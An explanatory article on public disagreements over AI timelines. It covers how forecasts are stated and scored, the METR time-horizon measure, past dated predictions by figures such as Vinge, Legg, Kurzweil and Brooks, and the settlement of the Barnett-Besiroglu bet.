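# Public disagreements over AI timelines: which were updated, which were settled and which were left to drift

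## What is an AI timeline, and what would count as settling a dispute about one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or have some stated effect on the world. A complete timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but most people quote a single year. Researchers, forecasters and critics have argued about timelines in public since the 2000s, and the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed in that time. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) relays an observation by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, "short" timelines meant ten to twenty years and "long" ones meant no sign of human-level AI within thirty. "Short" now means about five years or less, and many people with "long" timelines say ten or twenty.

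Two people who want to settle a dispute about an AI timeline first have to find out whether they disagree. They may be quoting different points on similar probability curves, or forecasting different events.

### One curve, several dates

Ord's chief example is a curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. For each year, the curve shows the probability he assigned, in early 2026, to AI first matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in that year. It rises steeply to a peak and then declines slowly, because AI could reach that level decades after the peak year but hardly more than a year or two before it.

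| Point on the curve | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 | 10% |
| Mode (the single likeliest year) | 2028 | 27% |
| Median (as likely as not to have happened) | 2030 | 50% |
| 90th percentile | after 2050 | 90% |

Kokotajlo thought the event probably would not have happened by the year he considered most likely, and his 90th percentile was more than two decades after that year. Any of these dates is an honest answer to "when?". Ord remarks that most people hear a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

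Newspapers confused a forecast's mode with its median in January 2026, when the Guardian and others reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their errors, including comparing his old mode, 2027, with a new median. (AI 2027, the scenario his group published in April 2025, was named after the mode.) His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so his forecast was two or three years later, but part of the reported change came from comparing different statistics.

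Other forecasters instead give the probability that AGI (artificial general intelligence) will have arrived by the end of each year. Tom Davidson did this in an older report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Using only historical analogies, he arrived at central estimates of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his forecast has no median this century.

### Which event, and how fast after it

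The milestone, meaning the event being forecast, varies at least as much as the statistic. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but definitions differ. The big surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the milestone on Kokotajlo's curve.

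The choice of milestone changes the numbers considerably, even when the same people give them on the same day. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Its members' probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

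Suppose two people both say "AGI by 2030". One means AI that could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, and the other means AI that outdoes the top experts at nearly everything. Suppose also that by the end of 2030 AI can keep the books, answer the phones and write the software, but the best editors and research directors still have better judgment. The first person would be right and the second wrong, even though they said the same thing. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things whose date people may be forecasting, including an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Even careful record-keepers mix such forecasts, as in the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians, which includes a 2020 statement about a "point of no return" and a 2023 figure for when AI could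 replace remote jobs.

The obvious remedy is to replace the claim with an event that an outsider could check. Ord resists this. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether it had arrived. Ord answered that precise milestones distort in their own way. For example, a forecast about 99% of remote jobs becomes a forecast about the last 1%, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons that have nothing to do with the danger. Ord seems right when the purpose is planning a career, but the reader is right about settling disputes, which requires an event that people can recognise.

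Takeoff is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is a separate question from when that begins. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and its earlier post, Kokotajlo in January 2026 expected the Automated Coder in late 2029 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year later. His colleague Eli Lifland expected them in early 2032 and January 2035, three years apart, so the two disagreed about both the start and the speed. A forecaster can also expect a later start but a faster takeoff than a model predicts. Lifland thought the group's own computer model put the Automated Coder about a year and a half too early and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half too late.

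### METR's time horizon

Many of the later arguments lean on one measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

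p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter; with *b* = 1 it is a quarter of *h*.

An AI with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do, so the figure does not mean that it works alone for two hours. It also can't do everything a person does in two hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

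The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In version 1.1 of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days from 2023 on. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).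 According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon had by then reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months.

People can accept every point on that chart and still disagree by decades about AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. According to METR's January note, a single setting in their model, for how much harder or easier each further doubling gets, can shift the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2050. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple may also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

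Performance on test tasks also differs from performance on real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. METR's new tasks also suggest a gap. When models had to design AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

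### Odds and scores

To make a bet, a forecaster has to name an event, a date and odds. At odds of 3 to 1 against, someone betting that the event will happen risks 1 to win 3. If the event has probability *p*, their expected gain is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. At *n* to 1 the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1). If both sides of a 3 to 1 bet are betting on their beliefs, one puts the probability above 25% and the other below it, but onlookers can't tell how far apart they are. They could be at 26% and 24%, or at 90% and 1%.

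Forecasters who state a probability can be scored on it. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But a single score is mostly luck, since even someone who sincerely says 80% expects the event not to happen one time in five. Scoring therefore needs many questions that resolve soon, which makes it hard to use in a dispute about 2060.

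### How a dispute ends, or doesn't

Resolution is the clearest way to end a dispute about an AI timeline. It is a ruling, under terms fixed in advance, that the event did or did not happen. For example, two people might bet on whether an AI will win gold at the mathematics olympiad by a certain year and name a judge to decide the bet from the results. Grading one's own forecasts is a looser method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numbers against events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Their check is useful, but no opponent had agreed to the method.

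A concession is an admission by one side that it has lost, and it needs no judge. The researcher Ajeya Cotra came close to one when she wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative in March, ten months before they fell due. (She was correcting herself and had no particular opponent.)

Opponents can also converge without a ruling. Ord notes that after 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for his long timelines, moved earlier. Such convergence need not last, and Kokotajlo has since moved earlier again. In a one-sided revision, only one party moves. For example, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revised his forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* after a year in which horizons grew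 faster than before but did not make the very large jump he had thought possible.

The remaining disputes drift, meaning that nobody rules on them, concedes or moves closer to the other side, and people either carry on arguing or drop the subject. The dispute over whether AGI is already here looks like an example. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems qualify, while Ord uses a somewhat stricter definition, and the two sides have no shared test that could decide between them.

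A dispute can drift even when neither side is stubborn. Suppose two forecasters in December 2026 have median dates for AGI at the end of 2030 and the end of 2060, and both are asked whether METR's 50% horizon will at least double during 2027. Both have seen the same chart. The first says 90%, and the second, who doubts that test results carry over to real work, says 80%. The horizon doubles, so their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04. An onlooker who had thought them equally credible should multiply the odds in the first forecaster's favour by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the onlooker's credence in that forecaster from 50% to 53%. Reaching 90% would take nineteen such results in a row, all independent of one another, and the pieces of AI news in a single year are far from independent.

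The failure of AGI to arrive is weak evidence too. Suppose each forecaster gives AGI the same chance every year until it comes. Medians 4 and 34 years away then imply yearly chances of about 16% and 2%. A year without AGI has a probability of 84% on the first view and 98% on the second, so it raises the onlooker's confidence in the later date only to 54%. Even if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2030, after the first forecaster's median date, the onlooker's confidence would be about 65%.

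New evidence quickly favors one forecaster over another only if they gave it clearly different odds beforehand. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. The group itself read a METR report on Anthropic that autumn as implying such a speed-up. If an opponent had given it a 40% chance beforehand, this one finding would have shifted the odds in the opponent's favor by a factor of at least ten, more than nineteen doublings of the chart would have.

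## What became of the dated predictions of the 2000s and 2010s?

Before 2020, few people who predicted a date for human-level AI also gave a probability, so their records mostly show what they did when the date approached or passed.

### Dates still ahead

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, kept to his dates. In a 1993 essay, later reprinted in an anthology as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this the singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would come after it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

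According to Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said in a 1997 interview that his estimates of when the singularity would occur had not changed, though he did not think it was certain to happen. In 2003 he still called the range reasonable, and he kept the same schedule in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference. He died in March 2024, almost seven years before the end of that range, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

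Vinge based his dates largely on the growth of computing power, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's processing power by 2010, a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030, and robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. The hardware came on time or early. Moravec had put the brain at about ten trillion operations per second, and Shane Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards already ran at roughly that speed. (Moravec had by then raised his figure for the brain tenfold, but supercomputers had passed that too.) Human-level AI did not follow. Vinge had said the strongest argument against his own forecast was that people might have all the computing power they needed and still not know how to organise it. Moravec hardly changed his long-range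 date. His fifty years run out in 2038, and in his later book *Robot* he put humanlike machines at about 2040.

In that 2009 post, Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, concluded that the main question was now whether anyone could find the right algorithms. For ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, adding that sceptics would deny it when it came. In the post he worked out a probability distribution for the date for the first time, with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

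A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% confident of an 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman then named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and did not change his range.

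Legg has kept the date 2028 ever since, but its meaning has changed. In 2011 he gave it as his median and 2050 as the year by which he was 90% sure, a much longer late tail than the one he had defended to Shulman. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expected AGI around 2028. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he applied the date to an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also cover feats such as new scientific theories, to take another three to six years. His original phrase, "roughly human level", could mean either milestone, so he has either held his forecast for more than a quarter of a century or moved it back by several years.

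The dates for two of Legg's shorter-range predictions have passed. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, and a machine first passed that mark in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match was Gato, which his company published in 2022. Both predictions were right about the direction but two or three years early.

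The inventor Ray Kurzweil is famous for two dated predictions. The first is that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", as quoted in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both in text. Kurzweil also expects a singularity in 2045, in which people merge with their technology. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted this second prediction in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), as did Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Allen mainly disputed how fast brain science and AI were advancing. Kurzweil repeated both dates in a 2024 book.

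The first of Kurzweil's predictions may already have come true in a weak form. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges had five-minute text conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires a much harder test.

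### Dates that have passed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became famous for warning that AI would kill everyone, began by trying to build it himself. In a 1999 email, *Re: Singularity?*, he gave 2020 as the date for the singularity if he was not running things, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, but said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. He did make a forecast in a later email, *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which put the singularity between 2005 and 2020, and more probably between 2008 and 2015. He afterwards explained that he had started with the narrower range and widened it until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it, but 2020 passed without one.

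Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made his best-known prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

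Elon Musk has repeatedly replaced one near date with another. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In 2020 he said that AI vastly smarter than humans was less than five years away. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he said that this might happen by the end of the year and would happen by 2027 at the latest. He acknowledged the pattern in 2023, when he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", after Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, while predicting that it would drive better than a human by the end of that year. Critics have offered to bet against him.

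Musk's predictions about taxis are the easiest of his to check. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports that Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November, Musk said Tesla would double its fleet, which had started at 30. Paying customers still rode with a Tesla employee in the front seat. Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and he counts none of them as fulfilled.

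The psychologist Philip Tetlock had heard answers like Hinton's many times. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and went back to those whose forecasts had failed. Some said they were right but early. Others said that the event had almost happened, or that they had only predicted it under conditions that never came about. Any of these excuses may be true in a given case. But experts whose forecasts came true seldom asked whether they had merely been lucky, so experts gave successes much more weight than failures when judging their own theories.

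Saying that Hinton was right about radiologists but early is a weak defence, because he was giving career advice. A student who starts medical school in the United States needs about nine years to qualify as a radiologist, so whether to start depends almost wholly on timing. Hinton also said that he had meant only image analysis. That makes his original claim more plausible, but it removes the reason for the advice, since radiologists also do a lot of other work.

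Yudkowsky could have said that his conditions were not met. He had once written that he would have a reasonable chance of bringing about the singularity by 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and nobody did. That would excuse the targets in his plan, though not the forecast of 2002, which had no such condition. He did something that is not on Tetlock's list and disowned his early self. His website told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. (The 2002 forecast misses that cut-off by three weeks.)

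*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early work was not enough. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had explained why he was slow to see the danger of AI but had never publicly addressed his overconfidence about dates. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made some of them. Some readers thought it unfair to use work that its author had disowned, while others replied that a disowned prediction is still part of a track record. The disavowal suggests that Yudkowsky no longer reasons as he did in 2000, but it doesn't show how much less he trusts his own forecasts, which someone deciding whether to defer to him would want to know.

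### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

People remember the boldest forecasts, so predictions by famous people are a poor sample. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a larger sample, collected earlier by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Wang and Potter had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, using the median if the author stated one and the midpoint if the author gave a range.

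Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years or so. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, so they suspected that newer predictions had the same biases. That comparison is weak because 15 is a small number and recent long-range forecasts had not had time to fail.

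They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a suggestion by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that death, which gives the law little support. AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies AI timelines, later edited the same data and found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017). If people were fitting their predictions to their own lifespans, older forecasters should have predicted a much shorter wait.

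Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. That entry appeared for 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. Brooks, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong recalculated the results by profession. The table shows his percentages alongside the median dates that AI Impacts found for predictions made since 2000.

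| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a good deal, so the claim that experts and laypeople sound alike does not hold. Predictions of "about twenty years" did recur, mainly among futurists and people who were trying to build AGI. The last two medians come from only six forecasters each.

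AI Impacts also found that the typical predicted wait hardly depended on when someone made the prediction. The predicted date therefore kept receding, which looks bad for the forecasters but need not be an error. The very earliest forecasters were the most optimistic. All six of their predictions gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. When AI Impacts compared the public predictions with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave dates about a decade later, and the rest roughly agreed. People who expect an early date are presumably more likely to announce it, in which case a record of public predictions will make a field look more optimistic than it is.

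### Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018 Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, and so far he has. He predicted that some things would happen "by" a certain year, but for many more he wrote "no earlier than" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050.

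In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. The first judgment depends partly on his wording, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. For example, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. The prediction counts as correct, even though he says it was far too optimistic.

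He concedes that he did not foresee large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, or how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. He hoped for a laboratory robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but has seen nothing close. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and marked himself down because language models had no lasting memory. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations from April 2025.

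Elsewhere he grades himself generously. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts this as correct because of large language models. But those models are deep neural networks trained by deep learning, so it is hard to see how they go beyond it.

The most contestable prediction concerns driverless taxis. Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He admits that Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like that, eight years ahead of his date. He does not count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and he puts such cases in a separate category, "hemming and hawing".

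A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave Brooks some support. Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo replied that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Brooks is holding the industry to its 2018 promise of a car that never needed a person's help, though for a passenger, a car with nobody at the wheel is surely driverless.

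Brooks has since applied a looser standard to a similar prediction. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he ruled early on seven items, including one that driverless taxis would not be in fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028. For that item he agreed to count cars with remote helpers. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. The concession was fair and left his prediction standing, but the same concession on the San Francisco item would have made that prediction wrong.

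After those rulings, Brooks had no predictions left to judge before 2030, and he retired the long tables. Nineteen predictions remain, and a few come close to a timeline for AGI. He expects no AI with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none in his lifetime that understands people as a six-year-old does. He has not said how to tell whether an AI has reached the level of a mouse, and he wrote in 2018 that he would need a whole new blog post to explain that prediction.

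## Which public bets have been settled, and how?

Brooks decides for himself whether a car counts as driverless. Bettors have to agree on such definitions with an opponent beforehand, and the loser usually has to pay. The public bets that have ended were about particular tests and contests that AI might pass on the way to AGI.

### Two events out of seven

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, told the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author put the chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and worried that it would push those leaders to act hastily. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more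 than one of seven events would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in their own favour.

| Subject | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | An AI scores above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
| Scale | A company trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent |
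| Mathematics | An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator |
| Programming | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in a test called APPS with its first answer |
| Olympiad | An AI earns gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) |
| Housework | A robot washes dishes, empties the dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests |
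| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

Two readers took the offer. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500.

Critics objected at once that these odds were consistent with the alarm. Someone who risks $1,500 to win $500, as Helm-Burger did, can expect to gain only if the chance of at least two of the events happening by 2030 is above 75%. The even-odds version required a probability above 50%. A person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently turn down both bets. Barnett needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even on average, and he said he expected to lose it. The two sides could therefore have agreed that at least two of the events would probably happen.

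Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance ought to give them a much higher one. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems. The alarm had described a similar world, in which AI became superb at writing software while its understanding of physical surroundings hardly improved. Of the seven events, its author thought only the MMLU and APPS scores likely, and the two mathematics milestones possible. The list therefore assumed an answer to part of the disagreement, namely whether AI has to master ordinary physical tasks before it becomes dangerous. The author retracted the alarm as unconstructive but still offered to take the even-odds bet.

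The takers needed only two events out of seven, which made their side of the bet easier than it looks. Suppose each event had a 25% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others. The chance of none is 0.75^7, or 13%, and the chance of exactly one is 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6, or 31%. That leaves 56% for two or more, so even someone who thought every single event unlikely should have bet against Barnett and Besiroglu. (Better AI tends to improve several scores at once, so the events were not independent and the real advantage was probably smaller.)

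Other readers doubted that people who feared AI would want the money. Helm-Burger could earn at most 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, in a world he thought might be in serious trouble by then. He said the sum would not change his life and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. Some commenters suggested a loan instead, in which the person who expects disaster gets the money first and repays it with interest if the world survives. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts.

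One reader later wondered whether the small number of takers showed that people did not really believe in the short timelines they professed. Barnett's explanation was that few people had noticed how weak some of the tests were. The offer was also capped at $1,000, and at least one other reader wanted to bet but thought the money had gone. In the comments, a reader who worked with robots expected at most one of the seven events by 2030, while another expected all seven by 2024.

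### Conceding years early

Barnett changed his mind in stages. In June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored about 50% on MATH, up from the previous record of 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard, and only then downloaded the problems and found many were routine. The old record came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He concluded that the test was easy, and brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

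An opponent argued instead that if nobody had tried a better model on MATH, existing models had been more capable than anyone knew, which was also a reason to expect AGI sooner. The opponent offered a second bet on a harder test. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and did not want to do the research for a replacement.

In November 2022 Barnett said he would probably lose the bet. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he said he had not lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. When a reader suggested that a planned £900 million British supercomputer would meet the $1 billion condition, he replied that the condition concerned the cost of a single training run. He said he was not looking forward to years of people declaring victory early, and that if he did win, it would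 probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both men paid. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out better than he feared.

Barnett's review of the bet is harsher than most of what his critics wrote. He was "quite shocked" at his poor reasoning on almost every milestone:

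- Guessing at random gives 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years.
- The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. If that had continued for another three and a half years, the $1 billion condition would easily have been met.
- He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no real mathematical insight.
- DeepMind had shown that a wrong program could pass all the APPS test cases, which he had missed.
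- He had accepted an opinion about how hard olympiad gold was from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former contestant, who may have exaggerated.
- He had meant the Tesla condition to describe a human-level driver, but had not worked out how often human drivers make mistakes.

He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. An afternoon's checking in April 2022 could have caught most of the errors on this list, so the loss is stronger evidence of how little work went into the forecast than it is about long timelines.

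The strict result on 1 January 2026 was closer than the early concessions suggest. The olympiad condition was certainly met, in July 2025. The MATH condition was very probably met too, since OpenAI reported a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024. The remaining doubt is whether models had seen the test problems in training, which the terms forbade. One commenter cited a study in which models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems, and another replied that awkward numbers can make the problems harder for people too.

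The other conditions are doubtful or failed. Average scores on MMLU had passed 90%, but researchers had found in 2024 that more than half of the virology questions they checked contained errors, so even a perfectly informed AI could score below 80% in that subject. No published estimate put a training run near 10^30 operations, and whether one had reached $1 billion depended on the rental price of computing power. Laboratories had largely moved on from APPS to newer programming tests. No company had published the error rates the terms required for the dishwashing robot or Tesla's software.

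Barnett had foreseen part of this. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, he said he expected to lose unless something strange happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the tests he had chosen. Traders there gave his side an 8% chance for 2026 and 2% for 2030.

Barnett still disagreed with the alarm after his concession. A reader argued that he should now accept its dates, which implied dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. He answered that the software impressed him much more than before, but that regulation or war could still delay a radical change in human life. His median estimate for that change was 2047 at the time.

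### Olympiad gold by 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on one of the same milestones, but without money. They had argued about the speed of AI progress in November 2021 and looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano (2022) described the resulting bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. At the IMO, the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn gold under those time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% after inviting him to revise it and getting no revision. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

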